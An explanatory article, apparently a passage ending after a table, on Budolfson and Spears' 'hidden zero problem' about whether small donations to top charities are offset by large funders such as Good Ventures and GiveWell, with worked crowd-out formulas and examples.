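# The Hidden Zero Problem: Budolfson and Spears on the Marginal Impact of Charitable Donations

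## What is the hidden zero problem?

The hidden zero problem is an argument that a donation to an excellent charity may do no good, even if everything evaluators believe about the charity is true. In *The hidden zero problem*, Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears (2019) start by observing that the good a donated dollar does is the product of several factors, so it is zero if any factor is zero. They are most suspicious of a factor that evaluators tend to leave out, which is how much a charity's budget grows when somebody gives it a dollar. In their example, a billionaire tops the charity up to a fixed budget, whatever smaller donors give.

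The chapter appears on pages 184 to 201 of *Effective Altruism: Philosophical Issues*, a collection that Hilary Greaves and Theron Pummer edited for Oxford University Press. Budolfson is a philosopher. Spears is an economist and demographer at the University of Texas at Austin whose research includes child health and survival in India, so the criticism comes partly from someone who works on the problems these charities address.

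### Effective altruism and the evaluation of charities

The political philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* (2016), describes effective altruism as both a philosophy and a social movement. Its members try to do as much good as they can, usually by giving a set share of their income to whichever aid organisations get the best results. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, put the demand more strictly, saying that donors must maximise the benefit their donations bring about. A donor who accepts this has to ask what difference her own money makes, as well as whether the charity is honest and well run.

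Few people can work that out alone, and charity evaluators offer to do most of it for them. The best known is GiveWell, an American organisation that studies aid programmes, publishes estimates of what they achieve per dollar, and directs donors' money to the ones it rates highest. The estimates are often expressed as the cost of achieving a result. Gabriel quotes a figure of $3,340 for saving a life, where a life means sixty years in full health. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), the organisation committed $418 million in grants in 2025. It rates programmes in multiples of a benchmark and sets a threshold at the level where it expects to have enough money to fund every programme rated above that level. More money therefore lowers the threshold, which GiveWell moved from 8 times the benchmark to 6 in 2026.

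The marginal effect of donations is the change in an outcome caused by one more dollar. It can differ a good deal from the average effect. Suppose a vaccination charity has spent $8 million and saved 2,000 lives, an average of $4,000 per life. If it went to the worst-hit districts first, saving another life with new donations may cost $5,000 or $10,000.

The other concept is room for more funding, which is the additional money a charity could spend well in a given period. According to Gabriel, the usual limits are the organisation's capacity, the supply of skilled staff, the difficulty of finding the right recipients, and political support for the work. Even a charity with a superb record is a poor place for a donation if it has no room for more funding, because the money will sit in a bank account or be spent on something less valuable.

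An evaluator who considers both concepts can tell donors much of what their money will do. The evaluator still has to determine whether one particular person's gift leaves the charity with more money than it would otherwise have.

### Gabriel's objection

Gabriel raised this doubt before Budolfson and Spears did, and they cite his article in *The Hidden Zero Problem*. He began from a principle held by effective altruists, that an action has impact only if nobody else would have done the same thing in its place. They use this principle in career advice. Someone who takes a job at a charity may merely displace an equally good applicant, while someone who takes a job in finance and gives away much of the salary is doing something the next applicant almost certainly would not do. Gabriel applied the same test to the donations, asking whether a larger donor would fill the gap if a small donor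 stopped giving to a top charity.

He thought it very likely. In a follow-up post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, he gave three reasons. First, the top charities have limited room for more funding. Second, large donors follow the evaluators' recommendations or apply similar standards. He named the foundation Good Ventures and the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Third, these donors have far more money than the top charities need. He concluded that the nets and medicines would have reached people anyway, and that an individual's gift often has little or no impact.

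His best evidence concerns GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. In December 2014 GiveWell estimated that GiveDirectly could use a further $25–30 million in the coming year, more than any other charity on GiveWell's list. In March 2015 a single $25 million donation from Good Ventures covered most of that gap.

Gabriel considered several explanations for why large donors had left funding gaps. They might have better uses for their money that are not open to individuals, such as founding new organisations, although one of GiveWell's founders had said that GiveWell knew of no large-scale opportunity that beat its top charities. They might fear that a charity with a single funder becomes less accountable and less secure. Or they might worry that paying for everything would leave ordinary supporters with nothing to give to, and so limit the movement's growth. Gabriel replied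 that donors with any of these motives could still step in if small donations fell, because they have money to spare and letting people die for lack of it would go against their principles.

This is an inference from motives. The GiveDirectly grant shows that a foundation can fill most of a charity's gap at once. To show that small gifts have no effect, one would also need to know that Good Ventures would have given less if the public had given more, and Gabriel offers no case of that kind.

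His observations have also aged differently, and the one about wealth has grown stronger. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an increase from the $175 million previously committed for that year, in partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving has since made its largest grant ever together with GiveWell, $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation's net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of which Good Ventures supplied $212 million.

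It is now harder to assume that charities have limited room for more funding. GiveWell maintains that needs and opportunities far exceed its resources. It depends on donations, so it has reason to say this, but some evidence supports the claim. In the comments on a forum post, *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a GiveWell employee recalled that many people had assumed its grantmaking would reach at most about $500–600 million in 2026. When GiveWell came to expect more money, it found more programmes, and its projected grants roughly doubled. This evidence concerns GiveWell as a whole, whose research team has grown from 38 to 79 people in two years, and a single charity may still have little room. But it suggests that the amount a group of charities "needs" depends partly on how much money people expect them to receive.

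### The three factors

Budolfson and Spears gave the worry a mathematical form. Let G be the good done, A the charity's level of activity, B its budget and D the individual's donation. Then

dG/dD = dG/dA × dA/dB × dB/dD

Each fraction is a marginal effect, the change in the top quantity per unit change in the bottom one, and the equation is the chain rule from calculus. A gift does good by changing the budget, which changes the activity, which changes people's lives.

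For a charity that hands out mosquito nets, the factor dG/dA is the good that one more net does. If, for illustration, 1,000 nets save one life, dG/dA is 1/1,000 of a life per net. Randomised trials give evidence about this factor, which can shrink, for instance when the remaining nets go to places with little malaria.

The factor dA/dB is the number of additional nets the charity hands out when its budget rises by a dollar. If a net costs $5, including delivery, dA/dB is 1/5. Auditors and evaluators examine this factor when they study a charity's costs, and whether a charity has room for more funding is mostly a question about this factor. If the charity cannot hire the staff or get the government's permission for another campaign, its budget can rise without it handing out any more nets, and dA/dB is then zero.

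Multiplying these two factors gives 1/5,000 of a life per dollar of budget, or $5,000 per life. This is the kind of figure evaluators publish, and it describes the effect of adding $5,000 to the charity's *budget*. A donor who reads it as the effect of her *gift* assumes that dB/dD, the change in the charity's budget per dollar she gives, equals 1.

Spears and Budolfson call a factor of this kind a hidden parameter because effective altruists widely ignore it in their analyses. If it is zero, the whole product is zero, however large the other factors are. Better nets would not change this, and a gift to a charity ten times as good, at $500 per life, would still have no impact.

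Any factor in the equation could in principle be zero, but Budolfson and Spears most suspect dB/dD, because billionaires do top up charities to budgets fixed in advance, so its value could realistically be zero. A zero there would also be easy to miss. Researchers can study the good done per net and the nets per dollar in the field, because these are facts about the programme and the charity. But they can't learn from a trial of mosquito nets how the budget responds to a gift, because that depends on what other donors would do.

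Budolfson and Spears had reached a similar conclusion earlier by a different argument. In a 2017 presentation, *Epistemological, empirical, and ethical critiques of global ethics and effective altruism*, they argued that randomised trials are less reliable than many ethicists think. They added that even if the programmes work as well as people claim, individual donations are unlikely to have much impact, because of perverse incentives and principal–agent problems, in which people entrusted with a task have aims of their own. The argument from dB/dD takes the evaluators' figures as given, so it doesn't depend on scepticism about trials.

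The equation also helps to distinguish the billionaire case from a related puzzle. Discussing Gabriel's article for the IEET, the legal philosopher John Danaher described what he called the Efficient Charities Problem. He modelled it on the economist's joke that a banknote on the pavement must be an illusion, since somebody would already have picked it up. If big foundations want to be effective and accept GiveWell's advice, they should already be giving everything to the top-ranked charities, and an individual's gift should make no difference. Danaher stressed that this conclusion is conditional. Foundations may not be trying to be effective, or they may disagree with GiveWell, which ought to trouble the donors who rely on it. They may also be holding back on purpose so that the movement can grow.

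Suppose, though, that his conditions hold and the foundations have already given a charity all the money it can use. A further gift then increases the charity's budget, but dA/dB is zero because the charity has nothing useful to spend the money on. Evaluators already check for this zero when they ask whether a charity has room for more funding. The billionaire's charity passes that test because it still has a funding gap.

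### The billionaire example

Suppose the net charity has a target budget T of $10 million for the year. Other donors give a total S of $7 million. A billionaire has decided that the charity should have its $10 million and pays whatever is missing when the year's donations are in. Now one more person considers giving $5,000, which at the published rate should save one life. (These figures, too, are only an illustration.)

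| | Without the gift | With the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Other donors (S) | $7,000,000 | $7,000,000 |
| The individual donor (D) | $0 | $5,000 |
| The billionaire | $3,000,000 | $2,995,000 |
| The charity's budget (B) | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Nets handed out | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Lives saved | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The gift leaves the donor with $5,000 less and the billionaire with $5,000 more than he would otherwise have had. The donor's money does buy nets, but the billionaire would have bought the same nets if she had not given.

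In symbols, the budget is the larger of two amounts:

B = max(S + D, T)

As long as S + D is below T, the budget is T regardless of D, so dB/dD = 0. Once S + D exceeds T, the billionaire pays nothing and each further dollar raises the budget by a dollar, so dB/dD = 1. A very large gift can therefore raise the budget. If the individual gave $4 million instead of $5,000, the first $3 million would only replace the billionaire's money, and the last $1 million would raise the budget to $11 million, an average increase of 25 cents for each dollar given.

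Donations above T may do little good too, however. A sensible billionaire would set T at about the amount the charity can use well. In that case a dollar given below T doesn't change the budget, so dB/dD is zero, and a dollar given above T adds to a budget that is already more than the charity can use well, so dA/dB is about zero.

As long as the billionaire is willing and able to pay the rest, even the small donors' combined $7 million makes no difference to the charity's budget. If they all stopped giving at once, S would fall from $7 million to nothing, the billionaire would pay $10 million, and the charity would hand out the same two million nets. This makes the case different from a collective action problem such as voting, where what everyone does together matters greatly but one person's choice seems to make no difference. *The Hidden Zero Problem* cites a paper by Budolfson on such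 problems.

### Other values of dB/dD

Zero is one value among many. If no other donor reacts to a gift, dB/dD is 1 and the published figure applies to the donor as it stands: $5,000 saves a life. Between these cases lies partial crowding out, in which other donors offset some of the gift by giving less to the same charity. Calling the offset share the crowd-out rate c,

dB/dD = 1 − c

With a crowd-out rate of 0.4, a $5,000 gift adds $3,000 to the budget and saves 0.6 lives on average. When the billionaire tops up the budget to a fixed target, the crowd-out rate is 1.

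The value can also exceed 1 when a gift draws in other people's money, as matching campaigns promise. *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching*, a forum post, considers a $10 donation to GiveDirectly during a $5 million match. If the matching money would only arrive in response to donations, the charity gains $20 and dB/dD is 2. If the charity would have received the $5 million anyway, it gains $10 and dB/dD is 1, whatever the campaign advertised. The post also quotes GiveWell, which believed that if donors used up a match by Good Ventures, Good Ventures would give the top charities more in total than it would have given without the match. A large funder can therefore multiply small gifts or cancel them, depending on how its own giving responds to them.

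A gift does harm if dB/dD is below zero, meaning that the charity ends up with less money because somebody gave to it. Budolfson and Spears mention this possibility. For example, the billionaire might take a burst of small donations as a sign that the charity no longer needs him, and respond to a $5,000 gift by cutting his own by $10,000. The budget would fall by $5,000, dB/dD would be −1, and at the rates above one more person would die. Similarly, if a $5 gift costs the charity $8 to process and acknowledge, it leaves $3 less for nets. Both cases can happen even if nothing is wrong with the nets and the charity stays at the top of the rankings.

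### What the argument is about

Spears and Budolfson ask what effect an individual should expect from a donation, and therefore what an ordinary donor has reason to do. They do not argue that the top-rated charities should close or do something else. The chapter discusses only charities in global health.

The restriction to ordinary donors matters because the charity in the example does save 2,000 lives a year, at $5,000 each. Somebody must pay for that, and the billionaire has good reason to. If he raised his target by $5,000, and the charity had room to use the money, one more person would live, since no other donor would give less in response. An individual who gives the same sum adds nothing to the charity's budget, because the billionaire then gives $5,000 less.

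She may still have reasons to give to the charity. She may be unsure whether any billionaire will top it up, or a large funder may have adopted splitting, a commitment to pay only a fixed share of the gap whatever others give. The $5,000 that the billionaire saves may also do good elsewhere, but the equation covers only the good that a gift does through the charity that receives it.

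## How close to zero is the effect a donor should expect?

Spears and Budolfson claim only that dB/dD could be zero, which leaves open what effect a donor should *expect*. The expected effect is the average of the possible effects, weighted by their probabilities. A gift that will probably do nothing can therefore still have a substantial expected effect, if it has some chance of doing a great deal.

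Suppose she believes that a billionaire will top up the net charity with probability 0.7, and that with probability 0.3 no other donor will react to her gift. Then

expected dB/dD = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

At the published figure of $5,000 per life, she should expect to pay $5,000 / 0.3, or about $16,667. (The figures for the net charity are again only illustrations.)

Whether that is too much depends on her alternatives. If a charity that no billionaire tops up can save a life for $10,000, the net charity is still the better choice as long as the probability of topping up is below 0.5. The cost per life becomes extreme only when topping up is nearly certain. It is $50,000 at a probability of 0.9 and $500,000 at 0.99. Her choice therefore depends heavily on how reliably billionaires top up charities, which a few examples can't establish.

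The risk also doesn't average out over many donors. If a hundred people each give $5,000, they can expect to save 30 lives between them, but all their gifts depend on the same billionaire. There is a 70% chance that they save nobody and a 30% chance that they save a hundred people.

### Thresholds

A small gift can have the same expected effect as the average gift of its size even if the charity can only act in large steps. Suppose the net charity works in campaigns that each cost $50,000, hand out 10,000 nets and save ten lives. It saves up donations until it can pay for a whole campaign, so most gifts of $5,000 will not trigger one. But if a donor has no idea how much the charity has saved up, her $5,000 has a one in ten chance of completing the sum. Her expected effect is therefore 1/10 × 10 = 1 life, which is also the average effect of $5,000.

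The philosophers Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan have used this reasoning to argue against buying factory-farmed chicken. Norcross supposes that the industry reacts only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and then breeds 250,000 fewer birds a year. One person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering that cut, so she should expect to spare 25 birds a year, which is the number an average consumer eats.

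In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) replies with the example of Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard prints 20,000 a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. For one purchase to have an expected effect of one additional shirt, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the 18,001st. Given his sales record, the chance is far smaller, so the expected effect is close to zero even though a threshold exists.

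Budolfson argues that it is a mistake to assume that each of n people has a 1/n chance of pushing the total past the threshold. That might be reasonable for someone who knew nothing about where the threshold was, but people usually know something about the slack in a system, such as the meat that passes its date on supermarket shelves and goes to dog food plants. If the slack is reliable, it need not be large to make the chance much lower than 1/n. Similarly, the chance of casting the deciding vote becomes minute once one candidate has a dependable lead, even a modest one.

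How far this objection applies to charities depends on what happens to money that falls short of a threshold. Budolfson stipulates that Richard's shirts disintegrate after a month, so no stock carries over. But a charity can keep money in the bank, so a gift that triggers no campaign this year brings the next one closer, and over several years the number of campaigns depends on the total people give. For a charity like this, the average is a fair estimate of what one gift will do. The objection succeeds when the charity must spend the money by a deadline and the donor knows that the total will not come near the threshold.

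The argument for a near-zero effect is also strong in the billionaire case, because the billionaire's topping up is a reliable buffer. A small gift raises the budget only if the other donations reach the $10 million target without the billionaire's help. If those donations have totaled between $6 million and $8 million every year, they are about as likely to reach the target as Richard is to sell his 18,001st shirt. A donor who knows both the target and the past totals cannot appeal to a small chance of a large effect.

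The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) offers a different reply to Budolfson. If buffers give one person a reason not to bother, they usually give the whole group the same reason, so what each should do does not conflict with what all should do. This fits the billionaire case well, since even the small donors' combined gifts make no difference to the charity. The reply defends consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of acts matter morally, against the charge of being collectively self-defeating, but it does not imply that the expected effect of a gift is any larger.

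Côté and Steuwer discuss thresholds that nobody can locate. They criticise what they call myopic marginalism, which is predicting that the next dollar will achieve about as much as the last one did. They imagine a farmer whose field contains lumps of hardened magma that each take two people to lift. One worker can't move any of them, so a myopic marginalist would conclude that a second worker couldn't either, and would never hire anyone.

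Their main examples are harmful customs such as foot-binding and female genital mutilation. A family that abandons such a custom alone hurts its daughter's chances of marriage, so the first people a campaign persuades may end up worse off. Once enough families refuse, the others have no reason to continue and the custom collapses. After a thousand years in China, foot-binding ended within a generation. An evaluator who judged a campaign by its results shortly before the tipping point would have seen little or no benefit and advised donors to give elsewhere.

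Côté and Steuwer accept that mosquito nets are different, because each additional net does about as much good as the one before. They also see little difficulty with a water treatment plant, because an evaluator can find out its fixed costs in advance. Their argument succeeds for charities that try to change customs, where past returns are poor evidence of what the next dollar will do. A donor to such a charity can't assume that her expected effect is zero, but she has no good grounds for using the average effect either. She would need to estimate where the tipping point lies, and Côté and Steuwer doubt that she can do so by comparing other customs and countries.

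### How much do donors offset one another's gifts?

For the net charity, then, most of the uncertainty is about the crowd-out rate. Economic theory gives some reason to expect a high rate. If each donor cares only about the money she has left for herself and the total the charity receives, she is indifferent to who pays. Peter Warr showed in 1983 that moving income from one such donor to another leaves the total unchanged, because the donor who gains income gives that much more and the donor who loses it gives that much less. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian generalised this neutrality result in 1986. It holds as long as nobody loses more than she was giving.

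A gift out of the donor's own pocket is a slightly different case, because nobody has compensated her for it. Let w be the billionaire's wealth, x what he keeps, O what all the others give, and B the charity's budget. His own gift is B − O, so

x + B = w + O

As long as the billionaire is giving something, another person's dollar therefore affects his choice exactly as an extra dollar of his own wealth would. If he would give a share *a* of any new wealth to the charity, its budget rises by *a* dollars for each dollar that others give, and the crowd-out rate is 1 − *a*. If *a* is 0.05, a $5,000 gift adds $250 to the budget and leaves the billionaire with $4,750 more. If he has a fixed target, *a* is zero.

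James Andreoni weakened the assumption in papers of 1989 and 1990. He suggested that people also get a "warm glow" from giving, a satisfaction that depends on their own gift and not just on the total. Someone else's donation is then an imperfect substitute for theirs, so they cut back by less. In the billionaire case, how much the billionaire might cut back depends on his own warm glow. A foundation that ranks grants by lives saved per dollar, and would be happy for someone else to buy the nets, probably fits Warr's assumption better than the general public does.

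The measurements vary widely. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising*, followed more than 8,000 charities over time and estimated that each dollar of government grants reduces private donations by about 75 cents, mostly because the charities put less effort into fundraising. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Government Grants Crowd Out Fund-Raising by Charities* (2011), a charity that receives a $1,000 grant spends $141 less on fundraising and loses about $757 in donations as a result. Donors responded to the grant itself by giving $41 more. After counting the savings on fundraising, the charity has roughly $400 more to spend than it would without the grant.

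In a 2017 meta-analysis, Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers found that about two thirds of published estimates showed private donations falling when government support rose, while one third showed them rising. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by 64 cents on average, whereas in non-experimental data donations rose by 6 cents. A plausible explanation is that participants in an experiment are told about the government's contribution, while most real donors never hear of it. In a later study, written with Sarah Smith in 2014, Andreoni and Payne compared British charities that won lottery grants with others that applied unsuccessfully. Overall, the grants did not crowd out other income, and small charities benefited most.

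At the 75% figure, saving a life would cost $20,000. But most of these studies measure how small donors and charities respond to a large government grant, while the hidden zero problem concerns how a large funder responds to a small gift. A charity may well cancel a fundraising campaign after receiving $2 million, but is unlikely to do so for $5,000. However, a large funder usually studies a charity's accounts before deciding how much to give, which makes it more like the well-informed participants in the experiments. The best evidence about large funders' crowd-out rate is what they say and do.

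### What large funders do

GiveWell recognised the problem years before *The Hidden Zero Problem* appeared. In an early blog post, it considered setting a target for each top charity and having Good Ventures cover any shortfall at the end of the giving season. GiveWell rejected the idea because it would make individuals' choices between the charities practically meaningless. It also drew up a tentative plan for donors who thought its maximum target for a charity was too low. If such a donor reported her gift, GiveWell would raise the target by half the amount. For a charity that was going to reach its maximum anyway, the crowd-out rate would be 0.5.

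The fullest discussion is GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), which compares three policies. The first is "funging", effective altruists' word for a gift to one charity freeing another donor's money for other uses. Under this policy, Good Ventures would wait for individuals to give and then fill the remaining gaps. Under the second, matching, it would add a dollar for every dollar from individuals, but the public would largely determine how much each charity received. GiveWell chose the third, splitting, and recommended that Good Ventures pay for all of the most valuable opportunities, which came to $24.9 million, and half of the total for a wider group of good ones. Its recommendation for the year was about $44.4 million.

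If the commitment is credible, splitting solves the problem for that year. Suppose the net charity has a $10 million funding gap and the foundation has promised $5 million. Another $5,000 from an individual doesn't change the foundation's contribution, so the charity ends the year with $5,000 more.

Gabriel objected in his IEET post that other large donors may fill the gap even if Good Ventures holds back. He added that if they all hold back, students and other people of modest means have to pay for what billionaires could easily afford, which he considers unfair. This complaint makes sense only if small gifts do have an effect in that case. Whether other large donors would step in varies by programme. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) reports that other funders picked up some of the net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered but not paid for. For malaria medicine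 in Sokoto State, Nigeria, by contrast, GiveWell consulted officials, other funders and experts and put the chance of the government paying instead at practically zero.

GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates include adjustments for governments and other outside funders that might have paid for a programme, so the parameter is not entirely hidden from its readers. In a reply to a reader, GiveWell (2024) acknowledged that the percentages are subjective guesses, gave 20% as an example, and said that it publishes ranges to show the uncertainty. It has occasionally checked how often programmes it turned down were funded elsewhere, and hopes to do so more. A 20% offset would raise the cost per life saved from $5,000 to $6,250, which would leave the effect of a donation far from zero. However, the adjustments do not cover the possibility that GiveWell or Good Ventures gives less because an individual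 has given more.

Splitting has another weakness when unmet needs carry over from one year to the next. An individual's $5,000 gift reduces the gap that remains at the end of the year. If the foundation pays half the remaining gap each year, it gives $2,500 less the next year than it would have without the gift, $1,250 less the year after, and $625 less the year after that. After those three years, the charity is only $625 ahead, an eighth of the original gift. If unmet needs carry over in full, the crowd-out rate gradually approaches 1.

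Some needs don't wait, however. A child who goes without a net this year may die before the next campaign. If a share *e* of the unmet need expires each year before the foundation pays half of the rest, the part of a gift that meets needs nobody else would have met is

e + e(1 − e)/2 + e(1 − e)²/4 + … = 2e/(1 + e)

This comes to about $18 of every $100 given when 10% of unmet needs expire each year, $40 when 25% do, and about $67 when 50% do. Splitting therefore protects small donors best when the needs are urgent.

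A funder can also pay only part of a charity's budget. The Animal Welfare Fund, which pools donations from effective altruists and makes grants to animal charities, sometimes covers about 10% to 50% of an organisation's operating costs. It may do this partly to avoid crowding out small donors, although it also has limited money and may want charities to have several sources of income. The crowd-out rate depends on how much a funder changes its grant in response to other gifts, not on the share of the budget it pays. A fund that covers 30% of a budget may still cut its grant by $1,000 when it learns of a $1,000 gift.

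In 2016 Good Ventures abandoned splitting and began to follow a budget, set with the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), that did not depend on the size of the top charities' funding gaps. GiveWell now sets its threshold so that it can fill every funding gap above it. By GiveWell's own reasoning in 2015, any such policy recreates the problem for individual donors. Someone who gives $5,000 directly to a programme well above the threshold should therefore expect GiveWell's grant to shrink by nearly as much, if GiveWell hears of the gift in time.

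A donor can avoid that particular offset by giving to GiveWell itself, which adds to the money available for all its grants, but she may then wonder whether GiveWell can spend it. In the discussion of *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a commenter connected with another global health fund pointed out that GiveWell granted less than it received in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and about as much as it received in 2024. Money it has not yet granted can still pay for grants later.

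Coefficient Giving may also react, because it wants its funding bar, the lowest good per dollar at which it will still make a grant, to be about equal to GiveWell's. If GiveWell's bar stays higher, Coefficient Giving will consider moving more of its money to GiveWell. If other donors lowered GiveWell's bar, it would have reason to move money away. Its commitment for 2026 is already fixed, so small donors are more likely to face this offset in later years. Nobody has published an estimate of its size.

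## Is the good lost when a large funder gives less?

When the billionaire fully offsets a gift to the net charity, he keeps money he would otherwise have given away. The main reply to the hidden zero problem is that he may do some good with that money, and the product that Budolfson and Spears analyse does not include this good.

A longer formula can include it. Of each donated dollar, a share 1 − c raises the charity's budget, where c is the crowd-out rate. Let v be the good that a dollar does there. The other share, c, stays with the funder. Let q be the chance that he ever spends it, and w the good that a dollar does in his next use for it. Then

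value of a donated dollar = (1 − c)v + c·q·w

The variables v and w are easiest to read as multiples of the published figure, so v = 1 means the charity saves a life for $5,000. With the invented values c = 1, v = 1, q = 0.6 and w = 0.8, the gift is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of its face value, so the donor is in effect paying about $10,400 per life. That is much worse than the rate she read about, but the gift still does substantial good.

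The donor's gift is again worth zero if the offset is complete and the funder either never spends the money (q = 0) or spends it on something useless (w = 0). If he spends it on something harmful, w is negative and so is the value of her gift. When the offset is only partial, her gift still does some good even if the funder never spends the money he saves. At c = 0.9 and q = 0, it is worth 0.1.

The formula also changes the value of a matched donation. If donating a dollar causes a funder to give another dollar, c is −1 and the value is 2v − q·w, or 1.52 with the numbers above. The charity gets two dollars, but the value is less than 2v because the funder's dollar might have done good somewhere else.

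### What the freed money is worth

The size of w depends on what the funder would pay for next. Flynn-Do (2022), in *Giving Multipliers*, worked out an answer for Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving. To judge which fundraising groups deserved support, Founders Pledge needed to know what a dollar raised for an already popular charity was worth.

Flynn-Do treats all effective altruist funders as one agent with one budget, assuming that they have the same information and agree about how much good each option does. They therefore pay for the best options first and work down the list until the money runs out. The best option they haven't paid for sets the funding bar. When an outsider gives to something above the bar, the funders withdraw the same amount and spend it on that next option, so the outsider's dollar does exactly as much good as a dollar spent at the bar.

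Choosing carefully between charities can therefore matter less than their ratings suggest. Founders Pledge put the bar for work that helps people alive today at roughly 5 times the good done by GiveDirectly's cash transfers. Suppose a donor can choose between a charity rated at 20 times and one rated at 4. Her dollar does only 25% more good at the first, because the funders would have paid for that work anyway. Her gift frees their money for work at the bar, which is rated at 5, while a dollar to the second charity, which none of them would support, does the full 4. If she chooses between charities rated at 20 and 10, her choice makes no difference, since the funders would have paid for either.

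Large sums do a little less good per dollar, because the freed money goes to options further down the list, and each additional dollar does less than the one before.

Flynn-Do calls the model a large simplification. Funders disagree about what works and what matters, and some know of opportunities that others don't, so there is no single bar. A charity has to appeal to at least one funder to get money. Funders also don't offset gifts dollar for dollar. Some hesitate to pay for an organisation's whole budget, and a small charity that gets a first grant may grow and attract more funding. Funders who aren't paying attention may give a charity more than it can use, in which case no money moves to a better option.

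The disagreement about what matters affects w directly. Founders Pledge keeps separate bars for people alive today, for the long-term future and for animals. A donor who cares only about people alive today gets little of what she wants if the money she frees goes to a campaign for caged hens, however good the funder thinks the campaign is. The risk is smaller in global health. According to GiveWell, Coefficient Giving now estimates that GiveWell's recommendations and its own other global health grants have about the same threshold, so it makes little difference which programme gets the money.

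### Whether the funder spends it

Gabriel doubted that freed money does much good. In a 2016 IEET post, he argued that proven programmes with a high impact are rare, that foundations already struggle to give away what they have, and that the money might stay in the bank for ever. GiveWell has since found far more to fund than he expected. The concern that the money might stay in the bank is harder to dismiss, because it is about what foundations do with their money, not how many good programmes exist.

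*Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* (Todd 2021) took the opposite view. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, estimated that donors had committed about $50 billion to effective altruism. He had met people who wondered whether their gifts still counted. He asked them to imagine giving $1,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley that had recently received $11 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Either the centre ends up with $1,000 more, or Open Philanthropy gives it $1,000 less and makes another grant of about the same quality. In both cases, he argued, the gift does about as much good as Open Philanthropy's last $1,000.

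In terms of the formula, Todd was assuming that q·w equals v. The crowd-out rate then cancels, since (1 − c)v + c·v = v, so the donor only needs to know how much good the large funder's last dollar does. Todd thought it did a lot of good. Open Philanthropy expected the value of GiveWell's marginal grants to fall from about 10 times that of cash transfers to 7 or 8 times, a drop of at most 30%.

A reply soon appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as a "red team" exercise, an attempt to find flaws in a position. Its author pointed out that whether a gift frees any useful money depends on how Open Philanthropy decides what to spend. If it gives away a fixed sum each year, the freed $1,000 goes to the next best grant and Todd is right. If it instead funds everything that meets a fixed standard, it would already have funded any grant that was good enough, so the $1,000 stays in the account.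 The same happens if staff time to study proposals limits its giving. In these last two cases, a gift to a malaria charity is close to a gift to Dustin Moskovitz. The critic thought a fixed annual sum the least likely policy, because Todd himself estimated that the movement was giving away only about 1% of its capital a year.

Todd answered that Open Philanthropy uses a standard, but that the standard changes. He imagined donors with $10 billion. The first $1 billion does 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion does 100, and the $100 billion after that does 10. The donors can fund all of the first band and nine tenths of the second. If small donors add $1 million, it also goes into the second band and does 100 units per dollar. The large donors average 190 units per dollar, but their last dollar also does 100.

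The effect of small gifts may take years to show. Suppose the large donors had planned to give $1 billion a year for ten years, and small donors give $1 billion in the first year. The large donors should now give $100 million that year and $1.1 billion in each of the next nine. They still spend their full $10 billion over the decade, but anyone who looked only at the first year would conclude that they had offset 90% of the small gifts and kept the money.

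Todd's answer works if the large donors eventually give everything away. A fortune that grows by 5% a year while its owner gives away 1% never shrinks, and in 2021 small donors had to trust that the money would be spent later. Part of the $50 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Any dollar that a small donor had freed for him but that he had not yet given away did no good. Money was scarcer for the remaining funders after the collapse, so a freed dollar was more valuable to them.

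The two sides agreed more than their titles suggest. Both recommended that small donors look for things that large funders can't easily support, such as a talented acquaintance whom no foundation has heard of, or a grant too small to be worth a foundation's time. Todd added political campaigns that can't legally accept more than $5,000 from one person. For gifts like these c is close to zero, so it doesn't matter what a billionaire does with his money. But v may be low, because, as Todd warned, large funders have already looked at many of the organisations with funding gaps and turned them down.

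### Money left over when advanced AI arrives

*Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent*, another forum post, puts a number on q. It uses figures that Open Philanthropy published in July 2022. The worry is that a funder may still hold much of his fortune when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, and the post assumes that money will be of no use after that. If he spends a fixed share f of his starting capital each year and AGI arrives in t years, the share he has spent by then is

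q = min(f·t, 1)

The post treats a freed dollar like any other dollar of the fortune, so this is also the fraction of the freed dollar's value that survives. The table shows q for three spending rates. The first is within the post's range for Open Philanthropy's past spending (2–5%), the second is within the range Open Philanthropy was aiming for (8–10%), and the third illustrates a much faster pace.

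| Share of capital spent each year | AGI in 2 years | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 9% | 0.18 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

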